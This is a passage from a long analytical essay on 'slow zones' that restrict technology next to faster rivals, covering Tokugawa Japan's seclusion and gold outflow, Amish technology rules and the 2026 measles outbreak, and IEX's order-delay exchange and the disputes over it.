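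The shogunate found it hard to change its defences. In 1842 the military scholar Sakuma Shozan judged the defences of Edo poor, and others called for Western weapons, but the shogunate was short of money. It also feared that if it let the lords arm against foreigners, they might turn their weapons on the shogunate. For two centuries it had kept the peace by making sure that no lord had large ships or a modern army. These restrictions protected the slow zone from internal competition but also left it less able to resist foreign force.

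In 1846 the American commodore James Biddle anchored near Edo with two sailing warships and asked for trade. Officials refused, and Japanese boats towed him out to sea because there was little wind. Matthew Perry came in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers that could move without wind. He refused to take his business to Nagasaki, delivered a letter from the American president, and promised to return for an answer with a larger force. Edo got much of its food by sea, so a hostile fleet in the bay could starve the city without landing troops.

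Perry came back in February 1854 and had a treaty by the end of March. Bytheway and Chaiklin (2016), in *Reconsidering the Yokohama "Gold Rush" of 1859*, call it "innocuous enough", since it only let foreign ships call at certain ports for supplies. The treaties that opened Japan to trade came in 1858. Townsend Harris, the first American consul, warned that British and French fleets, fresh from another victory in China, would soon arrive with harsher demands. The shogunate signed his treaty that July and similar ones with other powers within months. These treaties, known as the "unequal treaties", let foreigners live and trade in the treaty ports under the law of their own consuls and stopped Japan from setting its own import duties.

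### How the open ports drained gold

The treaties also exposed Japan's low price of gold, which had caused little trouble while the country was nearly closed. In Japan, a gold coin worth one ryo, a unit of money, exchanged for four silver coins, which together contained about 34 grams of silver. The gold coin contained 6.4 grams of gold and 4.8 grams of silver. After subtracting the silver in the gold coin, we find that 29 grams of silver bought 6.4 grams of gold, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. Takahashi (2020), in *The Economics of Gold Coin Outflow in 1860s*, cites two studies that give 4.64. The ratio abroad in 1859 was about 15.2.

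Some economic historians give a higher figure for Japan, about 6.4, and another Nippon Foundation text gives about 11 for the whole Tokugawa period, though 11 does not fit the coins of the 1850s. By all of these figures, gold was cheaper in Japan than abroad. The American Numismatic Society's *Gold Coinage in Pre-Meiji Japan* explains that a government with an almost closed economy could overvalue one metal without driving the other out of circulation. Once foreigners could exchange coins, they had a reason to bring in silver and take away gold.

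Harris's treaty let them do so by requiring that foreign coins exchange for Japanese coins of the same metal, weight for weight. In Takahashi's example, a trader brings 100 Mexican silver dollars and receives 311 Japanese silver coins. He exchanges these for 77.75 gold coins, at four silver coins to one gold. The gold in them is worth $331 abroad, so he has more than tripled his money.

The shogunate foresaw this problem and, just before the ports opened in July 1859, issued a new silver coin that contained much more silver for its face value. A foreign dollar would then have bought a third as much Japanese money, and the profit in gold would have disappeared. The British and American representatives, Rutherford Alcock and Harris, protested that this cut the value of their countries' money. The shogunate could not keep the new coin without foreign consent, and gave it up after 22 days. Alcock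 agreed that the ratio was wrong, but he wanted Japan to correct it by raising the price of gold.

Foreign merchants rushed to the new port of Yokohama. *The Japanese Gold Rush of 1859* (McMaster, 1960) describes it as a fishing village of twenty or thirty huts on a mud bank. The exchange office limited how much silver each applicant could change, so traders invented partners, including a firm called Nonsense and Hookem. One man applied to exchange more than a sextillion dollars.

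Few traders tripled their money. The shogunate banned people from taking gold coins to the port and often refused to change silver, so the price of a gold coin there rose from $1.33 to about $2.50. Gold also became cheaper in Hong Kong as more of it arrived. Jardine Matheson, a large British trading company, made an average profit of 52% on its gold, but only 19% on its last shipment, in February 1860. That month the shogunate raised the official value of the old gold coin from 4 silver coins to 13.5. In the spring it issued a new coin with less than a third as much gold, and the outflow almost stopped.

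Estimates of the loss run from 10,000 ryo to 20 million, though both extremes are little more than guesses. Takahashi arrives at about 130,000 in two ways. The first starts from Jardine Matheson's gold purchases of $45,400. If the company had the same share of the gold trade as it had of Yokohama's exports, 21%, then merchants there bought about 85,000 coins in all. Allowances for other buyers bring this to roughly 100,000, and Takahashi adds 30,000 that Dutch merchants shipped. For the second estimate, Takahashi takes the silver coins that foreigners obtained, subtracts what they spent on silk and other exports, and assumes that they bought gold with the rest. With an allowance for imports that Japanese buyers paid for in gold, this gives about 132,000.

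The economist Fujino Shozaburo estimates a much higher 8.6 million ryo. He took the increase in silver in Japan's coins between 1858 and 1869, subtracted the silver that came from mines, trade and other foreign payments, and assumed that foreigners had brought in the rest to buy gold. His method therefore counts smuggled or undervalued exports as lost gold, and British officials at the time thought the trade records were far too low. Takahashi also gets about 130,000 ryo with this method, but only by making what he calls bold assumptions about trade, so the result gives the lower estimate less support than it seems to. The best estimate is still 100,000 to 150,000 ryo, mainly because merchants' own records support it.

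That is less than 1% of the roughly 21 million ryo of gold coins in circulation in 1858. The remedy did more damage than the loss of gold. Owners of old gold coins could exchange them for about three times as many ryo, and the shogunate minted more to pay its own bills. By 1869 about 67 million ryo of gold coins were in circulation. Wholesale prices in Osaka almost quadrupled between 1858 and 1867, and savings held in silver lost most of their value. Military spending and other factors also raised prices, but much of that spending was itself a response to the foreigners. Perry's ships had put one kind of pressure on Japan, and economic competition then affected people who had never seen a foreigner.

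### How much the long peace proves

Seclusion lasted about 215 years, from the expulsion of the Portuguese to Perry's treaty. This is good evidence that a government with firm control of its own territory can keep its weapons much the same for generations, as long as no stronger power seriously challenges it. We can infer little about how well the boundary would have held against such a challenge in, say, 1750, because nobody made one. The policy ended less than nine months after Perry arrived to challenge it.

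The shogunate knew about the Opium War, and the Dutch warned it in 1852 that an American expedition was coming. But a country with no steamships, no navy and no recent experience of war could not catch up in a year, or even in the eleven years after the Opium War, so better information would not have saved it. A slow zone that plans to rearm when danger appears needs more warning time than rearming takes, and rearming takes longer as the fast side moves ahead.

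The Tokugawa order might have collapsed even without Perry. Famine in the 1830s, debt and armed gangs had already weakened it. These troubles help explain why the shogunate fell in 1868, when domains it had allowed to rearm after 1853 overthrew it. They are a poor explanation for the opening of the ports, which came so soon after Perry's warships arrived.

The new government gave up the slow zone to regain its bargaining power. It built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy, and persuaded the foreign powers to give up their consular courts in 1899 and their control over Japan's import duties in 1911. The country could do this because it was a state of some thirty million people with its own taxes and soldiers. A smaller zone in the same position would probably have had to accept whatever terms the fast side offered.

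## The Amish in North America

The Amish are a Christian group whose ancestors came to Pennsylvania from German-speaking Europe in the 18th century. Unlike Tokugawa Japan, they have no territory, police or army, and they live among people who drive cars and own smartphones. Some peoples live in isolation under state protection, but the Amish sell furniture to their neighbours, build houses for them and shop in the same markets.

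The Amish also use more technology than many outsiders expect. *Technology*, a page from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, which studies the Amish, lists gas grills, shop tools and camping equipment among the things they readily buy. They try to keep out or alter whatever technology would pull their communities apart, rather than freezing it all at a particular date.

### How a congregation chooses

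Each Amish congregation, or district, has 20 to 40 households and its own rules, usually unwritten, called the Ordnung (German for "order"). According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and the church can excommunicate those who break that promise. Leaders update the rules when new issues come up, usually after hearing from members, and the whole congregation affirms them before communion each spring and autumn. North America has 3,285 districts, so there is no single Amish policy on any device.

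When a congregation considers a device, it asks what the device would do to the community. A car makes it easy to live and work far from one's neighbours, so members may hire a driver but not own a car. Television would bring outside values into the home. Most groups refuse electricity from the public grid but accept batteries, which are more local and easier to control, and some accept solar panels. The power source limits which devices people can use. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and Peaceful Societies cites a minister's point that an air compressor won't run a television.

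Members often try a device before their church has ruled on it. In 2004 Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began selling a computer for Amish and Mennonite businesses. It had a word processor, a spreadsheet and accounting software, but no internet, games or music. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026) that he never asked the church for permission. Some communities banned the machine because it was too much like an ordinary computer. More often, he said, communities wanted more programs than he would allow, made their own machines and "eventually drifted into the internet world". A trial lets a congregation see what a device does, but by the time the church rules, some members' businesses may depend on it.

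### The telephone, at a distance

Many congregations decided that a telephone was useful but did not belong in the house, where it would interrupt family life. Some Amish put phone booths near the road instead. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2024) describes a Maryland farmer who shares a landline, two minutes' walk from his house, with two other families. He can call a vet or a customer, but he is unlikely to walk there to chat.

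Mobile phones upset this compromise. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Ems describes a settlement from which about 100 construction crews set out each day. The crews needed to make calls from the road, and many members had already bought mobile phones. Several ministers wanted members to give up the phones because they feared private texts would lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography.

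The settlement's answer was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone powered by a vehicle's cigarette lighter, with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. The crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it cannot send texts or go online. It is also deliberately awkward to carry. The ministers hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary.

Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their churches' rules against it. One minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as room for individual judgement, which families and churches keep in check by talking about it. Hoover is more pessimistic about Lancaster County, where he says the Amish have found "loopholes" for smartphones, and he expects "a big split".

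A split might do less harm than it sounds, because the stricter and looser sides could each continue under their own rules. The Amish already start new settlements partly to resolve church conflicts. Japan had a single national policy, so one fleet could end it, but if a few Amish congregations accept smartphones, thousands of others can still refuse them.

### From farms to workshops

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish people in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Hardly any outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families that mostly stay Amish. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. With five children per couple, the population would keep growing as long as more than about 40% of them joined, leaving aside those who die young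 or never marry.

According to the profile, the population doubles about every 20 years, but its figures suggest somewhat slower growth. At the average rate since 2017, doubling would take 22 years. At the rate of the latest year, when the population grew by 10,245, it would take 28. Growth may be slowing, though a single year's estimate can mislead.

All these children need a living, and farmland is scarce. Black Forest Project (2025), a blog, carries a television report on an Amish farmer who left the Lancaster area for Littlestown, also in Pennsylvania. He said land cost $30,000 to $40,000 an acre in Lancaster County when he was looking, and about $7,000 where he bought. At those prices, his 120 acres would have cost at least $3.6 million in Lancaster County, compared with about $840,000 where he bought. These are one man's figures, but they show why parents with several sons can rarely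 buy each of them a farm nearby.

Some families move to cheaper land, and the Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026. Many others have stopped farming. Until the 1960s, most Amish people lived on family farms. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (1984) found that only 31% of 891 household heads in one settlement were farmers in 1982, an unusually low share at the time. Now fewer than 10% of households in some communities get their main income from farming, according to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, which calls the shift the biggest change in Amish society in a century. Amish people now make furniture and sheds, build houses for outsiders, or assemble recreational vehicles in factories. Some of the larger Amish businesses sell more than $5 million of goods a year.

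Amish America's *Do all Amish farm?* explains why many Amish people would rather run a shop at home than work in a factory. A factory job keeps the father away from his children for eight hours or more and exposes him to outside influences. It can also bring in more spending money than the community thinks healthy.

But a shop has to deal with customers in the way they prefer. Ems met a furniture maker whose business customers had moved their ordering online. He now uses a service that lets him exchange emails through his fax machine. A deli owner who kept his accounts on paper told Michigan Public (2013) that he would love to have QuickBooks, an accounting program. Construction work also loosens the rules. The historian Nolt observes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that restrictions on technology relax with distance from the home, so a church that forbids power tools in a home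 workshop may let a contractor use them on a distant building site. As more men took up building work, more of them spent their days under these looser rules.

The Amish thus faced economic competition mainly as sellers. Unlike a family that grows its own food, a family that sells cabinets to its neighbours cannot ignore how they place orders.

### Chatbots and the flip phone

In May 2026 the journalist Erik German reported in *New York* magazine that some Amish businessmen in Holmes County, Ohio, were using AI. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), which reposts the opening of his article, describes a church that bans smartphones and social media but allows electric bicycles, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, the men used chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and make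 spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company employs about 30 people, said that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." None of German's interviewees used a smartphone, and they went online almost entirely at work.

Few Amish people have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that comes to fewer than 2,000 people. This is one man's estimate, and Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* raises the question of whether it includes teenagers, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than adults can.

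Another of German's interviewees, Lewis Wengerd, had to research an excavating machine and had no computer to hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone and asked the chatbot. His church bans smartphones and permits flip phones, so he seems to have kept the rule. But when a congregation approves a phone that can only make calls, it probably assumes that a person will answer. New services have since changed what the same phone can do. A twice-yearly review can deal with this if somebody notices the change and thinks it worth raising.

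### Living by permission

The Amish also need the government to excuse them from some of its laws. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service under a draft, from schooling up to age 16, and from Social Security, the federal pension and insurance scheme.

The Amish won their Social Security exemption only after a conflict. They believe that the church should look after its own old and sick, and some refused to pay the tax. In 1961 federal tax officers seized three horses from an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania and sold them to cover his debt. Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups with such beliefs in 1965, which suited a community of farmers. Then more of the Amish began to employ one another, which the exemption did not cover. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish carpenter had to pay the tax for his Amish workers. Congress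 extended the exemption to cases like his in 1988, but Amish people who work for outsiders still pay.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for three fathers, two Amish and one Mennonite, whom Wisconsin had fined $5 each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, so outsiders organised and argued the case. The Court relied heavily on the long record of the Amish as a self-supporting, largely agricultural people, but far fewer of them farm today. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the Court should have asked what the children wanted. A child who leaves school at 14 and later leaves the church has to find work without a high-school education.

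The Amish depend entirely on their host countries for defence, because the Ordnung forbids members to join the military. They are better protected against shortages of old equipment, because Amish mechanics build machines to suit church rules and Hoover's workshop rebuilds woodworking machinery. But Hoover's computer runs on Linux and LibreOffice, free software that strangers maintain. A black-box phone depends on the mobile network, and when American carriers switched off their 3G networks in 2022, any box built for 3G had to be replaced.

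The Amish have therefore kept much of their way of life despite having little bargaining power. They run no government and sell hardly anything that Americans could not buy elsewhere. They have stayed separate partly because their neighbours like them, or at least see no reason to interfere.

### Measles

Amish limits on technology do not keep out disease. In 2026 Pennsylvania had the worst American measles outbreak in 35 years, mainly among the Amish and related groups. By November the state had reported more than 1,600 cases since April and nine deaths associated with measles, according to Hindustan Times' *Pennsylvania Races to Stem Measles Outbreak as Amish Wedding Season Draws Crowds*. Many families nurse their sick at home, so the true number is higher. In one valley, many people believe somebody brought the virus back from a horse auction in Lancaster County. Weddings with hundreds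 of guests helped it spread.

No Amish doctrine forbids vaccination, but in a 2022 survey only about 3 in 10 Amish families said they had vaccinated their children. In the Los Angeles Times' *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (2026), Hoover, who once ran a local medical centre, gave the usual reason: "Well, we never did before, and we came through all right."

The Amish had been protected from measles partly by their neighbours' immunity. Outbreaks are unlikely in a community where 95% of people are vaccinated, but the vaccinated share of American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. As that immunity declined, the Amish became less safe without having changed anything themselves. Measles reached them through the markets and auctions they need for trade, though it is not a pressure from faster technology.

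The Amish have also needed outside help to contain measles. State clinics had given 7,500 vaccinations since May, and one county nurse had given more than 400 doses in Amish homes, according to KIOS's *How word of mouth is helping an Amish community's fight against measles* (2026).

An outbreak can also make the surrounding society less tolerant. KSAT's *Blamed for the nation's historic measles outbreak* (2025) reports that after measles spread among Mennonites in West Texas in 2025, outsiders sent them messages demanding that they leave the country. The scrutiny made many of them less willing to trust health officials. In New York, which allows no religious exemption from school vaccination, a group of Amish schools has asked the Supreme Court to require one.

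### Could the Amish outlast their hosts?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that groups like the Amish may one day replace the society around them. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that birth rates have been falling worldwide for about 250 years and that governments have failed to reverse the decline. He expects world population to fall, the economy to shrink with it, and innovation to nearly stop. Meanwhile, groups with large families would keep growing if they could stop their young people from adopting mainstream culture. Refusing new technology would then put them at little disadvantage, because hardly any would appear. He compares them to the early Christians, who in his view outbred the rest of the Roman Empire.

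Hanson was less sure of this in an earlier post, Overcoming Bias' *The Insular Fertile Future*, because so many young people leave such groups. The Young Center's retention figure supports his later confidence, at least for the Amish. A study of 37,000 Amish households, described in Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?*, found that the very strict Swartzentruber Amish have the most children. If their children stay, the strictest groups will make up a growing share of the Amish. Jabberwocking's *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* is skeptical, and attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated.

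This reverses the usual selection argument, but only if the fast side stops developing. Hanson also makes an exception for a world that achieves "full AGI", meaning AI that can do all the work people do. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about a slow zone beside an accelerating AI race.

Even without AI, the Amish would take a long time to replace the surrounding population. They would reach 300 million in about 190 years if they doubled every 20 years, or in about 265 years at the latest year's growth rate. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that so many people could not all live in small rural communities. They would either have fewer children for lack of land or move to cities, where they would mix with everyone else. The shift from farms to workshops looks like an early stage of this, although most of their children still join the church.

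Hanson warns that the mainstream could force such groups to change while they are still small, and he urges it not to. The Amish will be harder to overlook as they grow. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, thinks their growth could reshape land use, health and public services in rural areas, and a scholar in Religion Watch's report expects outsiders to turn "a much more skeptical gaze" on them. Excusing 400,000 people from Social Security and from fighting places little burden on the United States. If the Amish doubled every 20 years, they would number more than 13 million in a century, and the exemptions would burden other Americans far more. If they became the majority, they would have to fight or find someone else to defend the country. Hanson mentions this obstacle but does not say how they would overcome it.

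## Stock exchanges that slow down trading

IEX, an American stock exchange, makes every incoming order wait 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) before it can trade. The exchange otherwise runs on modern computers, and its customers trade the same shares on faster exchanges at the same time. It is therefore a very narrow slow zone in constant contact with the fast side. Two other exchanges, one in the United States and one in Taiwan, also used to trade more slowly than their peers but have stopped doing so.

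### How a fast trader picks off an old price

American investors can trade the same share on 17 exchanges, according to Mondaq's *From Rigid Routing To Best Execution* (2026). News of a price change takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, Judge Rosenbaum writes in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

Many of the prices on an exchange come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share all day. They earn money from the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker on Exchange B offers to buy shares at $49.98 and to sell 1,000 shares at $50.00. A large order then pushes up the price on Exchange A, where buyers now offer $50.05. The market maker's offer to sell at $50.00 is now out of date, or stale, so the firm sends a message to cancel it.

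The message reaches Exchange B 210 microseconds after the price moved. A faster trader saw the same change, and its buy order arrives after 200 microseconds. It buys the 1,000 shares at $50.00, sells them on Exchange A at $50.05, and makes $50 with very little risk. The market maker has sold its shares for $50 less than it could have.

Traders call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive and a computer takes to react. A market maker can respond by buying faster equipment or by widening its spread. If it loses five cents a share on one trade in twenty, it has to earn about a quarter of a cent more per share on the other nineteen to make up the loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed because the others do, and investors bear the cost through the spread.

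Computers have also saved investors money. The same survey cites early evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. The complaint about the speed race concerns the last few microseconds, which help only the firms trying to beat each other.

### Faster traders, same profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moved before the other, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011.

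The typical profit per opening stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract, over those years. The first firm to arrive takes the whole profit, so rivals spend money on speed instead of undercutting each other, which is how competition usually shrinks an easy profit. In 2010 one company opened a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon provided an even faster route.

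Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading, which handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive, with frequent batch auctions. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

In the example above, the fast trader was 10 microseconds ahead of the market maker. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, that lead would matter only if the price changed so late that the fast trader's message arrived before the auction and the market maker's did not. This would happen about once in 10,000 price changes. Even then, several fast traders would probably want the stale offer, and they would have to outbid each other for it, pushing the price towards $50.05. Most of the $50 would then go to the market maker.

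*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions, though some had tested related designs.

### What the races cost investors

Races are hard to study because the losers' orders fail, and most market data leave out failed orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds trades in Chicago within a few microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation, but the public data still cannot show whether that explanation is correct.

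*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used better data. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data were 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. In the version from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute. The most common length for a race was 5 to 10 microseconds, though many lasted longer, and together the races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

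The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of the races, spread over all trading, at roughly 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. They estimated that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

They also estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. Rosenbaum writes that investors lose more than $5 billion a year, but the study supports only a rough estimate because it extrapolates from 43 days of data from one exchange. Even if the total is large, an investor who pays 50p on £10,000 has little reason to look for a slower exchange.

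### IEX and its coil of cable

IEX sends every incoming order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The coil alone would not help the market maker, because the market maker's cancellation has to go through the same cable and would still arrive after the fast trader's order.

The protection comes from IEX's software, which tracks prices on other exchanges and is not delayed by the coil. When it detects that a price is about to change, it moves or cancels the stale offers. In the example, the fast trader's order reaches IEX after 200 microseconds and leaves the coil after 550. If news of the change takes 341 microseconds to reach IEX, the software has about 200 microseconds to act before the order leaves the coil, so nothing is left for sale at $50.00.

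Faster cables and computers can do little to overcome IEX's delay. Even an order that reached IEX instantly would spend 350 microseconds in the coil, by which time the news could have arrived from the furthest data centre. The pressure from faster trading has a limit because signals cannot travel faster than light, but the pressure from a self-accelerating technology may have no such limit.

Better prediction is harder to keep out, because a trader who can tell a millisecond in advance that a price will move can get an order through the coil before it does. IEX can leave the coil as it is, but the software that makes the coil useful also has to predict price changes and keep up with traders. IEX has revised the software's formula over the years.

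IEX began in 2013 as a private trading venue, and Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* made it famous the next year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved it as an exchange in June 2016. At first the software repriced only hidden orders, which other traders cannot see. In 2020 the SEC let IEX reprice displayed orders too. Citadel Securities, a leading high-speed trading firm and market maker, sued to stop this and lost in 2022.

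In 2016 IEX handled less than 2% of American share trading, and for several years after that it handled roughly 2 to 3%. By the third quarter of 2026 it handled more than 4% of all American share trading and about 8.5% of the trading that takes place on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), a clearing house for options trades. IEX has lasted ten years and grown partly because the delay does its customers little harm. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for years loses nothing by waiting a third of a millisecond.

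### Two exchanges that gave up slowness

The New York Stock Exchange had opposed IEX's application, but in 2017 it added a 350-microsecond delay to NYSE American, a small exchange it owns. It removed the delay in 2019. NYSE American handled well under 1% of American share trading, but it had been tiny before the delay too, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether traders dislike delays. Its owner also had much larger exchanges without a delay, so it had little to lose by adding this one or removing it.

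For decades, the Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in periodic auctions throughout the day. By the end of 2014, it had shortened the interval between auctions to five seconds. On 23 March 2020, it switched to continuous trading to match international practice and to give investors faster trades and more information.

Taiwan's auctions were fifty times further apart than those Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested, and they dated from before the speed race, so their end is only weak evidence against frequent batch auctions. It does show that a slow zone can end without losing to a faster competitor. No other exchange in Taiwan traded the same shares, so investors could not simply move their orders to a faster one. The exchange gave up its auctions mainly because markets elsewhere worked differently.

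### Why exchanges keep selling speed

If races cost investors money, an exchange that ended them should attract customers. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, built a model to explain why this has not happened. Exchanges make little from trading fees, because traders can send their orders elsewhere if one exchange charges more. They make their money by selling services that make trading faster, such as data feeds and space for traders' computers next to the exchange's own. Traders would stop paying for these services if the races ended.

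The paper's 2019 draft counts 13 American stock exchanges, all with continuous trading. The 13 include IEX, which counts as continuous because it handles orders one at a time once they leave the coil.

Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year by selling speed. If one switches to batch auctions, investors move there to avoid the cost of the races. That exchange can charge them part of what they save, so it earns $15 million while the other earns nothing. The other exchange then switches too. Because the two are now equally good for investors, competition lowers their fees, and nobody needs to buy speed from either, so both earn almost nothing. An exchange that foresees this will prefer not to switch.

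A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, so it has more to gain from a slow design. In the model, it can win a large part of the market if it is the only one to offer batch auctions. But it has to recover the cost of setting up, and it may not have time to do so before the established exchanges copy it. NYSE American's 350-microsecond delay is an example of how quickly a large company can copy a design. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore consider ways for regulators to help, such as lowering the cost of entry or temporarily stopping others from copying the first exchange, much as some countries do for makers of new drugs.

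The model's assumption that investors go where trading is cheapest may be too optimistic, because most people leave the choice of exchange to a broker. Some exchanges pay brokers for orders, so a broker may have a financial reason to avoid a slow exchange even when using it would save the customer 50p.

### The rule that sends orders to small exchanges

American regulation has also helped IEX find customers. Rule 611, which the SEC adopted in 2005, bars an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange displays. If IEX displays an offer to sell a share at $29.99, a rival exchange cannot fill a buy order at $30.00 until somebody has taken IEX's offer. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026) notes that the rule covers only the best price on each exchange and has some exemptions.

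A new exchange with hardly any customers therefore gets orders whenever it displays the best price. Brokers also have to pay to connect to it, directly or through someone else. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) reports the SEC's view that this has produced too many exchanges. There were eight in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006.

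The rule helps only exchanges that are nearly as fast as the others, because it covers only prices that traders can get at once. In 2016 the SEC decided that a very small deliberate delay was acceptable, and its staff took this to mean less than one millisecond. The delay from IEX's coil is well within that limit. Holding a batch auction every tenth of a second would exceed it a hundredfold. Holding one every half a millisecond would meet it, and a trader with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit from that lead only about 2% of the time. An exchange could therefore stop most races within the limit, but it could not slow trading to a human pace without losing the rule's protection.

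On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that an SEC official said in October that the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027. Brokers would still have a duty to seek the best result for their customers, but they would have more freedom to decide that a small exchange was not worth using.

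IEX would probably survive without the rule, because large brokers are already connected to it and much of its business has come from hidden orders, which the rule never covered. A newer slow exchange would find it harder to get started. But every extra exchange is another place where a price can stay stale for a few hundred microseconds, so if some exchanges closed, there would be fewer stale prices to race for.

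### The dispute over IEX's options exchange

IEX has also extended its delay to options trading. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and similar securities, but about 1.5 million options, because each share can have options at many prices and dates. When the price of one share changes, a market maker may have to update thousands of quotes. Market makers supply more than 99% of the quotes in options, so if they become cautious, other traders have almost nobody else to trade with.

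The SEC approved IEX's options exchange in September 2025. In October, Citadel Securities, which says it handles 30% of trading in options on American shares, asked a federal court to overturn the decision. *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order* (Perera, 2025) reports that the firm had told the SEC that IEX wanted "an unprecedented quote-canceling scheme".

Citadel complains that IEX's rule is unfair. An investor may see a good price, send an order, and find that IEX cancelled the offer on the market maker's behalf while the order was in the coil. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), Citadel's lawyer told the court that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants". IEX responds that market makers will offer everyone better prices if they have less to fear from faster traders. It points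 out that spreads in options have almost doubled in ten years, though latency arbitrage may not be the only reason.

Citadel also argued that nobody had shown latency arbitrage to be a problem in options. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports that some of its smaller rivals had written to the SEC to say that it was. Both sides had money at stake, since a delay helps slower firms at the expense of faster ones.

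The court rejected all of Citadel's arguments on 29 May 2026. The law blog Notice & Comment explains that the judges held that the SEC did not need more quantitative data to support its decision. The ruling allows IEX to try its design in options but does not show how well it will work. The options exchange opened on 2 October 2026. Better evidence will come from the spreads that market makers offer there and from how often investors can trade at those prices.

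### Borrowed prices

IEX could not work without faster exchanges. Its options software relies on quotes from eleven of them, and many orders on its share exchange trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices displayed anywhere in the market. If all trading moved to IEX, the software would have no outside quotes to use. Frequent batch auctions could replace continuous trading everywhere, because they set a price from the orders they collect.

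A delay may even increase the fast exchange's influence over share prices. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay leads informed traders, who have information not yet reflected in prices, to concentrate on the fast exchange. Their trades move prices, so prices change there first. The slow exchange becomes safer for other traders but has less influence over prices.

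This trade-off is worthwhile for most of IEX's customers. Like the makers of mechanical watches, IEX can stay in business by serving the minority who want what it offers. It has kept its rule without much power over the market around it. Borrowing prices is also common. About half of American share trading happens off exchanges, and National Law Review notes that dealers there use the exchanges' displayed prices as a reference.

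Other slow zones can borrow from the fast side in this way only if they can take what they need without leaving less for others, as IEX does when it copies a price. But a slow zone that needs memory chips has to compete with the fast side to buy them.

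## Long-lived equipment and the memory chip shortage

Airliners, hospital scanners, factory controllers and weapons stay in service for decades, and their owners change them as little as they can. An engineer who replaces one chip in a flight computer may have to prove again that the computer is safe, and a scanner's maker may need a regulator's approval for a similar change. These requirements help keep the slow zone separate by keeping designs fixed, but they don't require anyone to keep making the parts.

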